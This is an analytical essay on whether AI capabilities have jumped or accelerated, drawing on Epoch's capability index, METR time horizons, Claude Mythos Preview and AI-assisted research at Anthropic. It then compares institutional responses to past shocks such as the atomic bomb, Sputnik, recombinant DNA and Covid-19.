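Epoch AI looks for the values that best fit all the published scores. Researchers can then compare two models that were given different tests, as long as other models were given both tests. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. A point has no meaning on its own, but researchers can use the usual number of points gained per year to convert any gain into months of progress.

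To calculate a model's time horizon, METR has people do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Time horizons have grown exponentially, so analysts usually plot them on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling appears as a straight line.

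### GPT-4 and the flat year

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Epoch AI gives it a score of 126.2, and no model scored higher until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, at 126.5, almost a year later. At the average pace of the time, a gain that small would have taken less than three weeks. METR currently estimates that both models have a time horizon of about four minutes.

The table compares some of the record-setting models with a straight line that Epoch fitted to all ten from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The line rises by just over 6 points a year.

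| Model | Release | ECI | Epoch's line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 123.0 | +3.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 129.2 | −2.7 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 130.5 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 131.1 | −1.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | September 2024 | 132.7 | 132.8 | −0.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | 135.6 | +2.1 |

GPT-4 started about six months ahead of the trend line, which caught up with it in September 2023. By February 2024, the best model was about five months behind the trend. Newer models closed that gap by September 2024. This looks more like a pause in progress than a level shift.

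The evidence for a pause is weaker than it looks in the table. Any line fitted to ten points will have some above it and some below. GPT-4's score is also uncertain, with a 90% interval from 121 to 130, so the frontier could have risen or fallen by several points that year without anyone knowing.

The timing of releases explains part of the jump. In an older version of the index, GPT-3.5, from March 2022, held the previous record of 118.6. Publicly released models therefore set no new high for a year, then rose about seven points, then gained almost nothing for another year. The rise came earlier inside OpenAI, because GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022.

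In the year after GPT-4's release, the top score stayed flat while developers behind the leader kept improving. Anthropic's Claude 2 scored 119.5 in July 2023, and Claude 3 Opus scored seven points higher less than eight months later, a gain about as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. A government that tracked only the top score would have missed the growing number of companies able to build a system at GPT-4's level.

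### Reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. A reasoning model writes out a long series of reasoning steps before it answers. Developers train it with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for correct answers.

Epoch fitted a separate line to the record-setting reasoning models and found that they gained 14 points a year, against 6 for the others. On the day o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the old one, a lead of almost nine months at the old rate. Reasoning models brought both a jump and faster progress, and the faster progress soon added more to the lead than the jump had. By June 2026 the reasoning line was about 18 points above where the old line would have been, or nearly three years of progress at the old rate, and the original jump made up only about a quarter of that lead.

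Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this pattern against alternatives. Its researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures, using only the data up to a given date, and checked how well each curve predicted the next six months. On the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, two separate lines gave the best predictions. The line for reasoning models began with a one-off jump and rose two to three times as fast as the line for other models. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the study could not determine a precise growth rate.

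The fourth measure, an index based on a test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. The test gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that companies hadn't been training for. The index also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to rule out a change. Still, the other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning is easiest to use, so the faster trend may not extend to work that is harder to check.

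In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated a 90% acceleration in the best ECI score to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. It also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon in October 2024. The choice of curve could account for some of this disagreement. An unbroken line with a single bend can't jump, so it has to steepen before the jump. Epoch's two later lines, extended backward, cross in about February 2024.

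Progress may also have sped up before reasoning models arrived. The best score by a non-reasoning model rose by 11 points between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and GPT-4.5 a year later. The average of 6 points a year is lower because it includes the flat year after GPT-4. Counting from the end of a flat year exaggerates the later pace, so 11 is probably too high. But if the underlying rate was closer to 11 than to 6, reasoning models raised it by about a quarter rather than doubling it.

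At the time, the change looked gradual to some close observers. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had thought time horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025 if companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning. Companies did expand it, but he saw no very large jumps. The doubling time for time horizons fell from about 185 days in 2024 to about 135 days in 2025.

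Faster progress can last for years and still be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons were growing tenfold a year by early 2026, compared with about threefold before 2024. It forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing spending. A company that uses 1% of its computing power for reinforcement learning can increase that share tenfold without buying more chips. A company that already uses 50% can only double the share, and after that its reinforcement learning can grow no faster than its total computing power.

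### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave it only to selected organizations because of its hacking abilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes "a striking leap" in its test scores. Anthropic's version of the ECI includes internal tests, so its scores don't exactly match the public ones.

On that index, a line through eight earlier Anthropic models rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the line, which is about five months of progress at that rate. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, scored only 1.0 point above the line, or less than a month of progress.

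Opus 4.7 is little evidence about whether normal progress resumed right after Mythos Preview, because it was a weaker model. The gap between them is better explained by their different size classes. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi argues that Mythos was above the trend because of its extra size, and that it probably also had a longer delay before testing. On this account, the gap is roughly what Anthropic gained by building a bigger model.

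Later Opus models support this, since these smaller models neither stalled nor suddenly caught up. Anthropic (2026) reported that Opus 4.8, released in late May, did not advance beyond Mythos Preview. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 rated it no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, the strongest model Anthropic then offered to the general public. On the public ECI, the Opus models rose from 155.0 in February to 161.6 in July, or about 14 points a year. Measured from Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the rate is between 17 and 18 points a year.

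Anthropic also tried fitting a change of slope instead of a jump. Progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 if the faster trend began with Opus 4.5, but by a factor of 4.28 if it began with Opus 4.6, released less than three months later. With so few data points, nobody could tell in April whether Mythos Preview was a one-time jump or the start of a faster trend.

The jump almost disappears on the public index. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd reports that outside analysts converted Anthropic's figures to the public scale and put Mythos Preview at about 161, which he was told might be slightly too high. Epoch's trend line for reasoning models stood at 159.5 at the time, so the model was at most about six weeks ahead of the field's trend. Anthropic's earlier models had been behind OpenAI's on this index, so the jump on a chart of Anthropic's models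 alone may partly show the company catching up.

Todd proposed a test. If Anthropic's index was the better guide, Mythos Preview should have a time horizon of around six hours at an 80% success rate, which would be six months of progress in two months. In May, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours. This is evidence against a six-month jump, but it doesn't rule one out because the figure was for an early version of the model.

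The jump was clearer in hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, mostly of how well models exploit known software flaws, into a separate index.

| Model | Measure | Months ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic's index | 5.1 |
| Opus 4.7 | Anthropic's index | 0.9 |
| Mythos Preview | Public ECI, converted | 1.3 or less |
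| Mythos Preview | Epoch's cyber index | 7 (90% interval 3 to 13) |
| GPT-5.5 | Epoch's cyber index | 3 (90% interval 1 to 5) |

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released 16 days after Mythos Preview was announced, was also ahead of the cyber trend, so hacking ability seems to have been rising unusually fast at more than one company. Epoch was less sure that Mythos Preview had made a comparable leap in finding new flaws. At 21 organizations that used the model, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 level, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, and a large search with older models might have found many of the same flaws. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

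A smaller gain followed the jump in cyber capabilities. Mythos 5 came out in June and succeeded in 36.7% of runs on CyScenarioBench, a test of complete attacks, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8. Two months is too short to establish a new rate of progress.

### The frontier from June to November 2026

Claude Fable 5 set a new ECI record of 162.5 in June, half a point above Epoch's line. When Epoch collected its data on September 1, no later model had beaten it, and the line had risen to about 165. The frontier was then a little over two months behind the line, well within the usual scatter.

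GPT-6 Astra then took the lead. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives it a score of 166, about where the line ran between September and October. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that by October 23, Claude Opus 5.5 was tied with GPT-6 Astra for first place, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had come closer to the frontier than any Google model since February.

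Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that these two newer models now top the index. Epoch's trend line reaches 168.6 in late November, and its 90% interval for the next record runs from 165.0 to 174.7. A new leader can therefore score six points above the line, equivalent to five months of progress, and still fit the trend that began in 2024. Establishing a faster trend would take several such models in a row.

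METR's November update supports the same conclusion. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) extended the time horizon with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes the result as continued exponential improvement in some abilities, with weaker performance on tasks that require judgment.

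So Mythos Preview left little trace in the public trend. Inside Anthropic, however, progress does seem to have become faster.

### AI-assisted research and a lasting change of rate

In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff had spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied data on unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

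Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's index had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably contributed in late 2025.

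These numbers could reflect both a jump and a faster rate of progress. At 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic made almost 23 months of progress in a year. If about five of those months came from a one-off jump with Mythos Preview, the remaining 18 amount to 1.5 times the old rate. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, and found that this also fit the data quite well. METR rejects the idea that there was only a jump.

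In the spring, Todd's preferred explanations were chance, catching up, and an unusually large increase in computing power that Anthropic couldn't repeat. The last explanation is now weaker, because *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration.

Whether AI can explain it depends on how much a more productive researcher speeds up progress. In April, Anthropic asked its technical staff how much Mythos Preview increased their productivity, compared with having no AI. The geometric mean of their answers was a fourfold gain. Anthropic estimated that this made overall progress less than twice as fast, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It said that doubling the speed of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it observed.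 After interviewing the people involved, it attributed the Mythos jump itself to human research.

Ryan Greenblatt interpreted the same survey differently. He estimated that a true fourfold productivity gain would make progress about 1.75 times as fast, much closer to doubling than Anthropic suggested. But he also doubted the survey and thought the real productivity gain was about 1.6-fold, which Todd converts into progress 1.2 times as fast. The survey was an informal, voluntary poll of employees, and an earlier METR study had found that software engineers greatly overestimate how much AI helps them.

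If an L-fold productivity gain makes progress L^α times as fast, Greenblatt's estimate implies that α is about 0.4, while Anthropic's statement that doubling the speed of progress would take a roughly fortyfold gain implies that α is about 0.19.

| Gain in researchers' productivity | Speed of progress if α = 0.19 | Speed of progress if α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 4-fold | 1.3 times | 1.75 times |
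| 10-fold | 1.5 times | 2.5 times |
| 40-fold | 2 times | 4.4 times |

METR's later estimate fits Greenblatt's exponent better. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes progress 1.8 times as fast. That speedup would require a productivity gain of a little over fourfold if α is 0.4, but more than twentyfold if α is 0.19. Anthropic seems to have moved toward the higher figure. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company publicly described the speedup as "not yet by a factor of 2", but called a speedup of more than two plausible in a private version of the same document.

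One reason for caution is that outsiders can't check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The factor of 1.4 for all developers could mean that METR underestimated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make the recent change look too large. It could also be that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to public tests than its competitors do. And the estimate applies to tasks with clear answers. METR (2026) considered Claude Mythos 5.2, a later model, a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on such tasks.

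AI-assisted research is nonetheless the best reason to doubt that normal progress follows a jump. A larger training run raises AI capabilities once, but a model that makes researchers more productive speeds up progress for as long as they use it, and its successor may speed it up again. This effect takes time to appear because researchers have to learn to use the new model and then finish the projects it helps with. Opus 4.7 followed Mythos Preview by only nine days, which was too soon to show it. Progress from late 2026 onward is a fairer test, and METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

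### AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2 is an older case with a longer aftermath. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes. Every two years since 1994, researchers have competed in a contest called CASP to predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. The main score runs from 0 to 100, and the organizers treat about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement.

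For the hardest proteins, the best team's median score had stayed at around 40 or below for a decade. DeepMind's first AlphaFold raised it to a little under 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 raised it to 87 in 2020. At the pace of the decade before 2018, that rise would have taken many years. But extending the trend from 2016 to 2018 would have given a score of about 78 in 2020, so AlphaFold 2 was only about a year ahead of that trend.

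Scores on the old measure then had almost no room to improve. DeepMind had published AlphaFold 2's code in 2021 and didn't enter the 2022 contest. Most of the leading teams that year built on AlphaFold 2 and made only small gains on single proteins. By 2024, entrants were getting the basic fold right for practically every protein segment in the contest.

Progress moved to a related problem, predicting how several proteins fit together. Between 2020 and 2022, scores nearly doubled on one measure of how accurately teams predicted the contacts between proteins, as researchers adapted AlphaFold's methods to these complexes. The methods worked less well for RNA, where the best predictions in the 2022 contest came from teams that relied on older techniques and human expertise. After the jump, then, progress plateaued on one measure, sped up for protein complexes and changed little for RNA.

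### Saturated tests and revised scores

The AlphaFold plateau reflects a problem that researchers had largely solved. In general-purpose AI, a plateau may mean only that the test has run out of hard questions. On a hypothetical test with a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.2, the ECI formula gives a score of 50% for a model with an ability of 150, 88% for one at 160 and 98% for one at 170. The last two models are as far apart in ability as the first two, but the gap between their scores is only about a quarter as large. Mistakes in about one in ten of the test's questions could be enough to hide that gap.

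Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 looked alike at first because some of the tests that people used to compare them were close to saturated. Some of the comparisons also used the weaker, early version of Mythos Preview. Epoch could see the gap only after researchers published harder tests.

METR's time horizon had the same problem even earlier. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and the model could solve 14 of them at least some of the time. The interval spans more than three and a half doublings. At four months per doubling, that is over a year of progress, so a jump of that size could go unnoticed.

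Estimates of the rate of progress are more reliable than individual scores. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task, including tasks that nobody finished. The doubling time of the time horizon changed by less than 10% in every variation. But an error as large as the normal difference between people could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is more than one doubling, so analysts can have more confidence in a change of rate over several years than in a jump by a single model.

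Even the measured rate of progress depends on whether equal steps on the time-horizon scale are equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. A model can therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through much of the easy range in 2024, so part of the acceleration that Epoch dated to that October may come from this uneven difficulty.

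Revised estimates can also change the recorded history of a jump. METR originally estimated a time horizon of 5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and 9 minutes for the November 2023 version. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models with a larger set of tasks and put both versions at 4 minutes. The flat year therefore appears only in the new estimates. METR says most of these lie within the old margins of error, which were wide.

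ECI scores also change as Epoch adds results and revises its method. In an older version, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2, while in a later one GPT-5.2 is slightly ahead. Fable 5.1 has scored both 164 and 166, a difference equal to almost two months of progress. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new statistical method that gives better-justified margins of error. But better statistics can't fix flaws in the benchmarks themselves. Of the benchmarks Epoch reviewed in October, it graded one as verified and three as flawed, and it lacked enough information to judge four more.

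A single score can also hide jumps in opposite directions. In Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra scores a record 170 on mathematics but only 164 on software engineering, three points behind Fable 5.1. If an advance in one field coincided with a slow year in another, the overall index would stay on trend.

Neither measure is very informative about messy work. In Hong's tests, six models tried real tasks from Epoch's staff, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from the ECI with data from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. In METR's November tests, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. If models suddenly became good at that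 kind of judgment, the change could matter more than any other in the ECI's history, yet scores on the tests that make up the index might barely change.

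## How institutions responded to nuclear weapons, Sputnik and other shocks

Progress in AI can return to its trend within months of a jump. Political scientists who have tracked policy over decades find that governments usually leave the laws and agencies for a subject alone for years, then change them a great deal at once.

### Long neglect and sudden bursts

In 1993 Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones named this pattern *punctuated equilibrium*. The older theory, incrementalism, held that each year's policy is last year's with a small adjustment. Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, write it as:

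Pₜ = Pₜ₋₁ + eₜ

Here P is policy in a given year, such as a program's budget, and e is a random adjustment. If this model were right, the yearly changes would follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution.

Between 1947 and 2009, spending on most US federal programs barely changed in a typical year. Moderate changes were scarce, and enormous ones were far more common than a normal distribution would predict. *Explaining Punctuations* (Baumgartner and Epp, 2013) measured this pattern in 3,581 yearly changes in categories of federal spending. It used l-kurtosis, a statistic that is 0.123 for a normal distribution and higher when most values bunch in the middle while a few lie very far out. L-kurtosis was 0.571 for the federal budget and 0.622 for defense alone. *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) found a similar pattern in many Western democracies.

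Jones and Baumgartner blame the way officials use information. A perfectly rational government would weigh every sign of trouble together. A single sign, such as hurricane damage, can swing wildly, but a weighted average of many signs changes much more evenly, so policy changes would again follow a bell curve. Real officials have more reports than they can read, so they watch a few signs and neglect the rest until one becomes impossible to miss. Before the photographs of abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq came out, plenty of information about problems at the prison was available, but policymakers treated it as irrelevant.

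The same habit leads to overreaction, because the few problems that get attention tend to get too much of it. In 1999, EgyptAir Flight 990 crashed into the Atlantic, killing 217 people, and American investigators attributed the crash to the relief first officer's actions. The crash killed about 7% as many people as the attacks of September 11, 2001, but drew far less than 7% of the response.

Suppose a government ignores an AI risk until policy has fallen 6 units behind. If the risk grows by 1 unit a year, the government does nothing for six years and then has to catch up all at once. If the risk jumps by 6 units in a day, the government starts catching up immediately. On this theory, a jump can end neglect as well as cause disruption, as long as it is big enough to notice. If the risk jumped by only 4 units and then grew by 1 unit a year, the government would wait another two years.

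The budget data only partly support this theory, because some of the bursts reflect outside events rather than shifts in attention. Spending on disaster relief had about two dozen extreme changes over the period while Social Security had none, and hurricane damage varies far more from year to year than the number of older people does. Baumgartner and Epp knew of no study that had measured which signs officials follow. Segal and Baumgartner later found that almost 65% of budget changes belong to trends lasting four years or more, though extreme changes are just as typical of those trends. A change of president made no difference, as about 10% of changes were extreme both in a president's first budget and in later ones.

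### Which disasters change the law

Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studies *focusing events*, the sudden and visible events that put a problem on the political agenda. In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), he examined how American policy changed after airline attacks, September 11, earthquakes and hurricanes. He concluded that attention turns into new policy only when the news media cover the problem, it matters to a large part of the public, an organized group pushes for a solution, and that solution already exists.

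American disaster law shows what happens when some of these are missing. Congress passed its first general disaster relief law in 1950, but didn't create a program specifically to reduce damage from all natural hazards in advance until 2000. The national earthquake program began in 1977, six years after the San Fernando earthquake and 13 years after a much larger one in Alaska. Congress acted within months of the 1993 Midwest floods, but its law still released most prevention money only after a disaster. From 1988 to mid-1996, the main federal grants for prevention were less than 2% of spending on general disaster relief, although a later study found that each dollar of prevention saved four. Birkland explains that politicians gain more from quick, generous relief than from prevention, which no popular movement demands.

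New law is also poor evidence that a government has learned anything. *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?* (Birkland, 2013) describes several common responses, most of which involve little learning. Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after September 11 without any real analysis of what had gone wrong. Other governments investigate and then ignore the findings, or adopt changes that have little to do with them. Birkland gives one example of real learning. After a careful investigation of the 2003 breakup of the space shuttle *Columbia*, NASA inspected heat shields much more closely and took steps to stop foam from damaging the wings.

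An overreaction can weaken protection against other dangers. In *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* (2009), Birkland argues that emergency crews in New York and at the Pentagon performed reasonably well on September 11, and that the failures were in areas such as intelligence and immigration controls. Congress nevertheless moved the federal emergency agency, FEMA, into the new Department of Homeland Security, and attention shifted from floods and storms to terrorism. FEMA then struggled to respond to Hurricane Katrina in 2005. The reorganization was at most one cause, because FEMA's decline had begun before September 11 and Birkland accepts that Katrina might have overwhelmed any agency.

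Applied to AI, this research predicts that institutions will pay little attention for years, then rush to adopt existing proposals that address whatever has just gone wrong.

### The atomic bomb

On August 6, 1945, an atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima, and almost everyone outside the secret program that built it learned that such weapons existed.

A few insiders began preparing for the consequences of nuclear weapons before Hiroshima. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime science, warned the secretary of war that any country with good scientific resources could catch up within three or four years. By July 1945 two War Department lawyers had drafted a bill to control atomic energy. Congress received a version of it in October, but many of the bomb project's scientists objected to the power it gave the military and to its penalties for breaking secrecy.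 Senator Brien McMahon proposed a civilian commission instead. A Senate committee hired a physicist to advise it and spent months learning the subject. President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946, just under a year after Hiroshima.

So Congress was surprised and had little expertise, yet it rejected the ready-made plan and wrote a different law within a year. The law's secrecy rules did more lasting harm. They banned sharing atomic information with other countries, including Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. McMahon later said he hadn't known about the wartime agreement that promised Britain cooperation. Britain developed its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

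Efforts at international control began just as fast. In January 1946 the United Nations General Assembly created an atomic energy commission in its first resolution, and in June the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented a plan to the commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic work and inspect every country, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted atomic bombs banned and existing ones destroyed before controls were set up. In December the commission backed the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent.

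Rivalry explains this failure better than surprise does. Soviet spies had reported on the bomb for years, and Stalin set up a crash program within two weeks of the attack on Hiroshima. Both sides understood what the weapon could do but disagreed about who should take the first risk, and a few more years of warning would probably not have settled that.

Surprise mattered more in 1949. On July 1, 1949, American intelligence analysts thought the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb was mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one on August 29. Bush and Conant's forecast, in a memo written five years before the test, was a little too early but closer than the official one. In January 1950, Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue, against the advice of the Atomic Energy Commission's leading scientists. A few officials had debated the decision with little time and almost entirely in secret.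 That resembles the narrowing of control that threat rigidity predicts, though rivalry pushed toward the same decision.

Lasting international controls on nuclear weapons came slowly. The International Atomic Energy Agency dates from 1957, and in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned all but underground tests. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature on July 1, 1968, almost 23 years after Hiroshima. By then five countries had the bomb. The treaty became possible partly because the two superpowers now shared an interest in keeping other countries from getting the bomb. It left their own arsenals in place, so it was a much weaker agreement than either side had proposed in 1946.

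### Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on October 4, 1957. The launch surprised the American public far more than the American government. In 1955, both countries had announced plans to launch satellites, and RAND, a research group that advised the air force, had predicted in 1946 that the first satellite would affect world opinion about as strongly as the atomic bomb had. President Eisenhower's main mistake was to underestimate how alarmed people would be.

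The United States responded quickly to the launch of Sputnik in October 1957. Eisenhower named a full-time science adviser in early November. On February 7, 1958, the Defense Department created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which would fund ambitious military research. In July Eisenhower signed the law creating NASA, and in September he signed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for student loans and for better teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. NASA opened on October 1, three days before the first anniversary of the launch.

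Much of the US response to Sputnik was ready before the launch. NASA took over an aeronautics agency that dated from 1915 and had about 8,000 employees. Members of Congress had already been working on federal aid for education, and Sputnik let them present it as a defense measure. As Birkland would expect, the shock drew attention to plans that already existed. The speed of the 1958 response is therefore a poor guide to how fast a government can act on a problem for which nobody has prepared a solution.

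Americans drew a partly wrong military lesson from Sputnik. The satellite was launched on a rocket designed as an intercontinental missile, and many Americans concluded that the Soviet Union was far ahead in such weapons. In August 1958, intelligence analysts thought it could have 500 of them in 1961 or 1962, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. But the first Soviet missile, though good at launching satellites, was too slow to fuel and too cumbersome to be a practical weapon. In September 1961, a new estimate put Soviet launchers at 10 to 25, fewer than the United States had. By then, the United States had begun a buildup that would produce 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

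Secrecy seems to best explain why Americans believed in a missile gap with the Soviet Union, with rivalry a close second. American spy planes had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956 without finding large numbers of missiles, so Eisenhower doubted the gap. But he couldn't publish the photographs, and they covered too little of the country to settle the matter, so his critics assumed the worst about how many missiles the Soviets had.

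The reaction to Sputnik suggests that a surprise can lead people to overcorrect. Before the launch in 1957 they had expected too little of Soviet rocketry, and for the next three or four years many of them expected too much, because they took the launch of a satellite as evidence of how many working weapons the Soviets had. An AI jump could mislead people in the same way if they treated a leap in mathematics, for example, as proof of an equal leap in hacking.

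Spending on space was just as uneven. It rose to about 4.4% of the federal budget in 1966, during the race to the Moon, and fell to around 1% by the mid-1970s. In Baumgartner and Epp's data, spending on space flight had four extreme increases and one extreme cut, and defense spending on atomic energy had three of each.

### Recombinant DNA

In June 1973, at a conference in New Hampshire, Herbert Boyer described experiments in which he and Stanley Cohen had joined pieces of DNA from different sources and made bacteria copy the result. Some attendees worried that researchers might create a dangerous microbe by accident. They asked the conference's leaders to write to the National Academy of Sciences, and the journal *Science* published the letter in September.

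The academy turned to the biochemist Paul Berg. In 1971 he had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a common gut bacterium, but he postponed the experiment after a colleague objected that the virus could cause tumors in animals. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers worldwide to pause the riskiest kinds of experiment. About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume, with safeguards matched to the danger. On June 23, 1976, three years after the conference in New Hampshire, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that set levels of laboratory containment and required weakened bacteria for some experiments.

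The scientists hadn't expected the recombinant DNA technique to become so easy so soon, but little else about their situation resembled 1945. Their success came mostly from expertise and openness. The people who first saw the danger understood it better than anyone, could stop the experiments themselves, and published what they knew. Hardly any money was at stake yet; Genentech, the first large company to use the technique, was founded only in April 1976. NIH paid for much of the research, so it could withdraw grants from laboratories that broke the rules.

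Those advantages also limited what the guidelines could do. They didn't bind private companies, although many promised to follow them. In 1977 Congress considered several bills to extend the guidelines to companies but passed none. The organizers at Asilomar also largely left biological weapons off the agenda. At the time, the Soviet Union was secretly building a huge biological weapons program that came to use genetic engineering, and a voluntary pause among academics could not affect it.

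Critics have asked whether the scientists overreacted. NIH began to relax the rules within about three years, as experiments suggested that the risks were smaller than many had feared. Some researchers lost a year or two of work to the pause. If the pause was a mistake, it was easy to reverse, unlike building 1,000 missiles or creating a new government department.

| Shock | First major measure | Time from shock | Lasting arrangement | Time from shock |
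|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, August 1945 | Atomic Energy Act | 12 months | Non-Proliferation Treaty | 23 years |
| Soviet atomic test, August 1949 | Order to pursue the hydrogen bomb | 5 months | Non-Proliferation Treaty | 19 years |
| Sputnik, October 1957 | ARPA | 4 months | NASA | 12 months |
| Recombinant DNA, June 1973 | Call for a pause | 13 months | NIH guidelines | 3 years |

The first measure came 4 to 13 months after each event, although the events differed greatly in how surprising they were. The time to a lasting arrangement varied much more and seems to have depended on whose consent was needed. One government could found NASA, and one agency could write the guidelines, but the treaty required rivals to agree. If AI follows this pattern, a country could pass a law within a year of a shock and still wait decades for an international agreement.

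### Covid-19 as an analogy for AI

People who worry about AI compare it with Covid-19 more often than with any other shock. In May 2020 Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* that the pandemic had offered the same advantages that people expect from gradual AI progress. Governments could learn from earlier outbreaks, had warning signs, and could have agreed in time that the problem was serious, but most of them wasted all three advantages.

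Health officials had learned some lessons from SARS, a related virus, in 2003, but those lessons applied poorly to Covid-19, which people could spread without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month to stock protective equipment and expand testing while the disease spread in China, and most did neither. Commentators were still dismissing it as no worse than flu in March 2020. Krakovna expects a similar response to AI, in which people who call the risk overblown seem prudent and those who want early action seem panicked. She concludes that gradual progress might not be much safer than a sudden jump unless institutions improve.

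Matthew Barnett, who also writes about AI forecasting, thought the pandemic was a better analogy for a sudden jump in AI than for gradual progress, because the virus went from absent to widespread within months. Under gradual progress, AI would do much valuable work long before it became dangerous, and its effects would be as obvious as those of cars, so he doubted that people would dismiss it until too late. Krakovna granted that AI would probably improve more gradually than epidemics do. But she pointed out that experts had warned of a pandemic for years, and that seeing useful AI everywhere might reassure people. Someone with a harmless robot at home could conclude that stronger systems would be harmless too.

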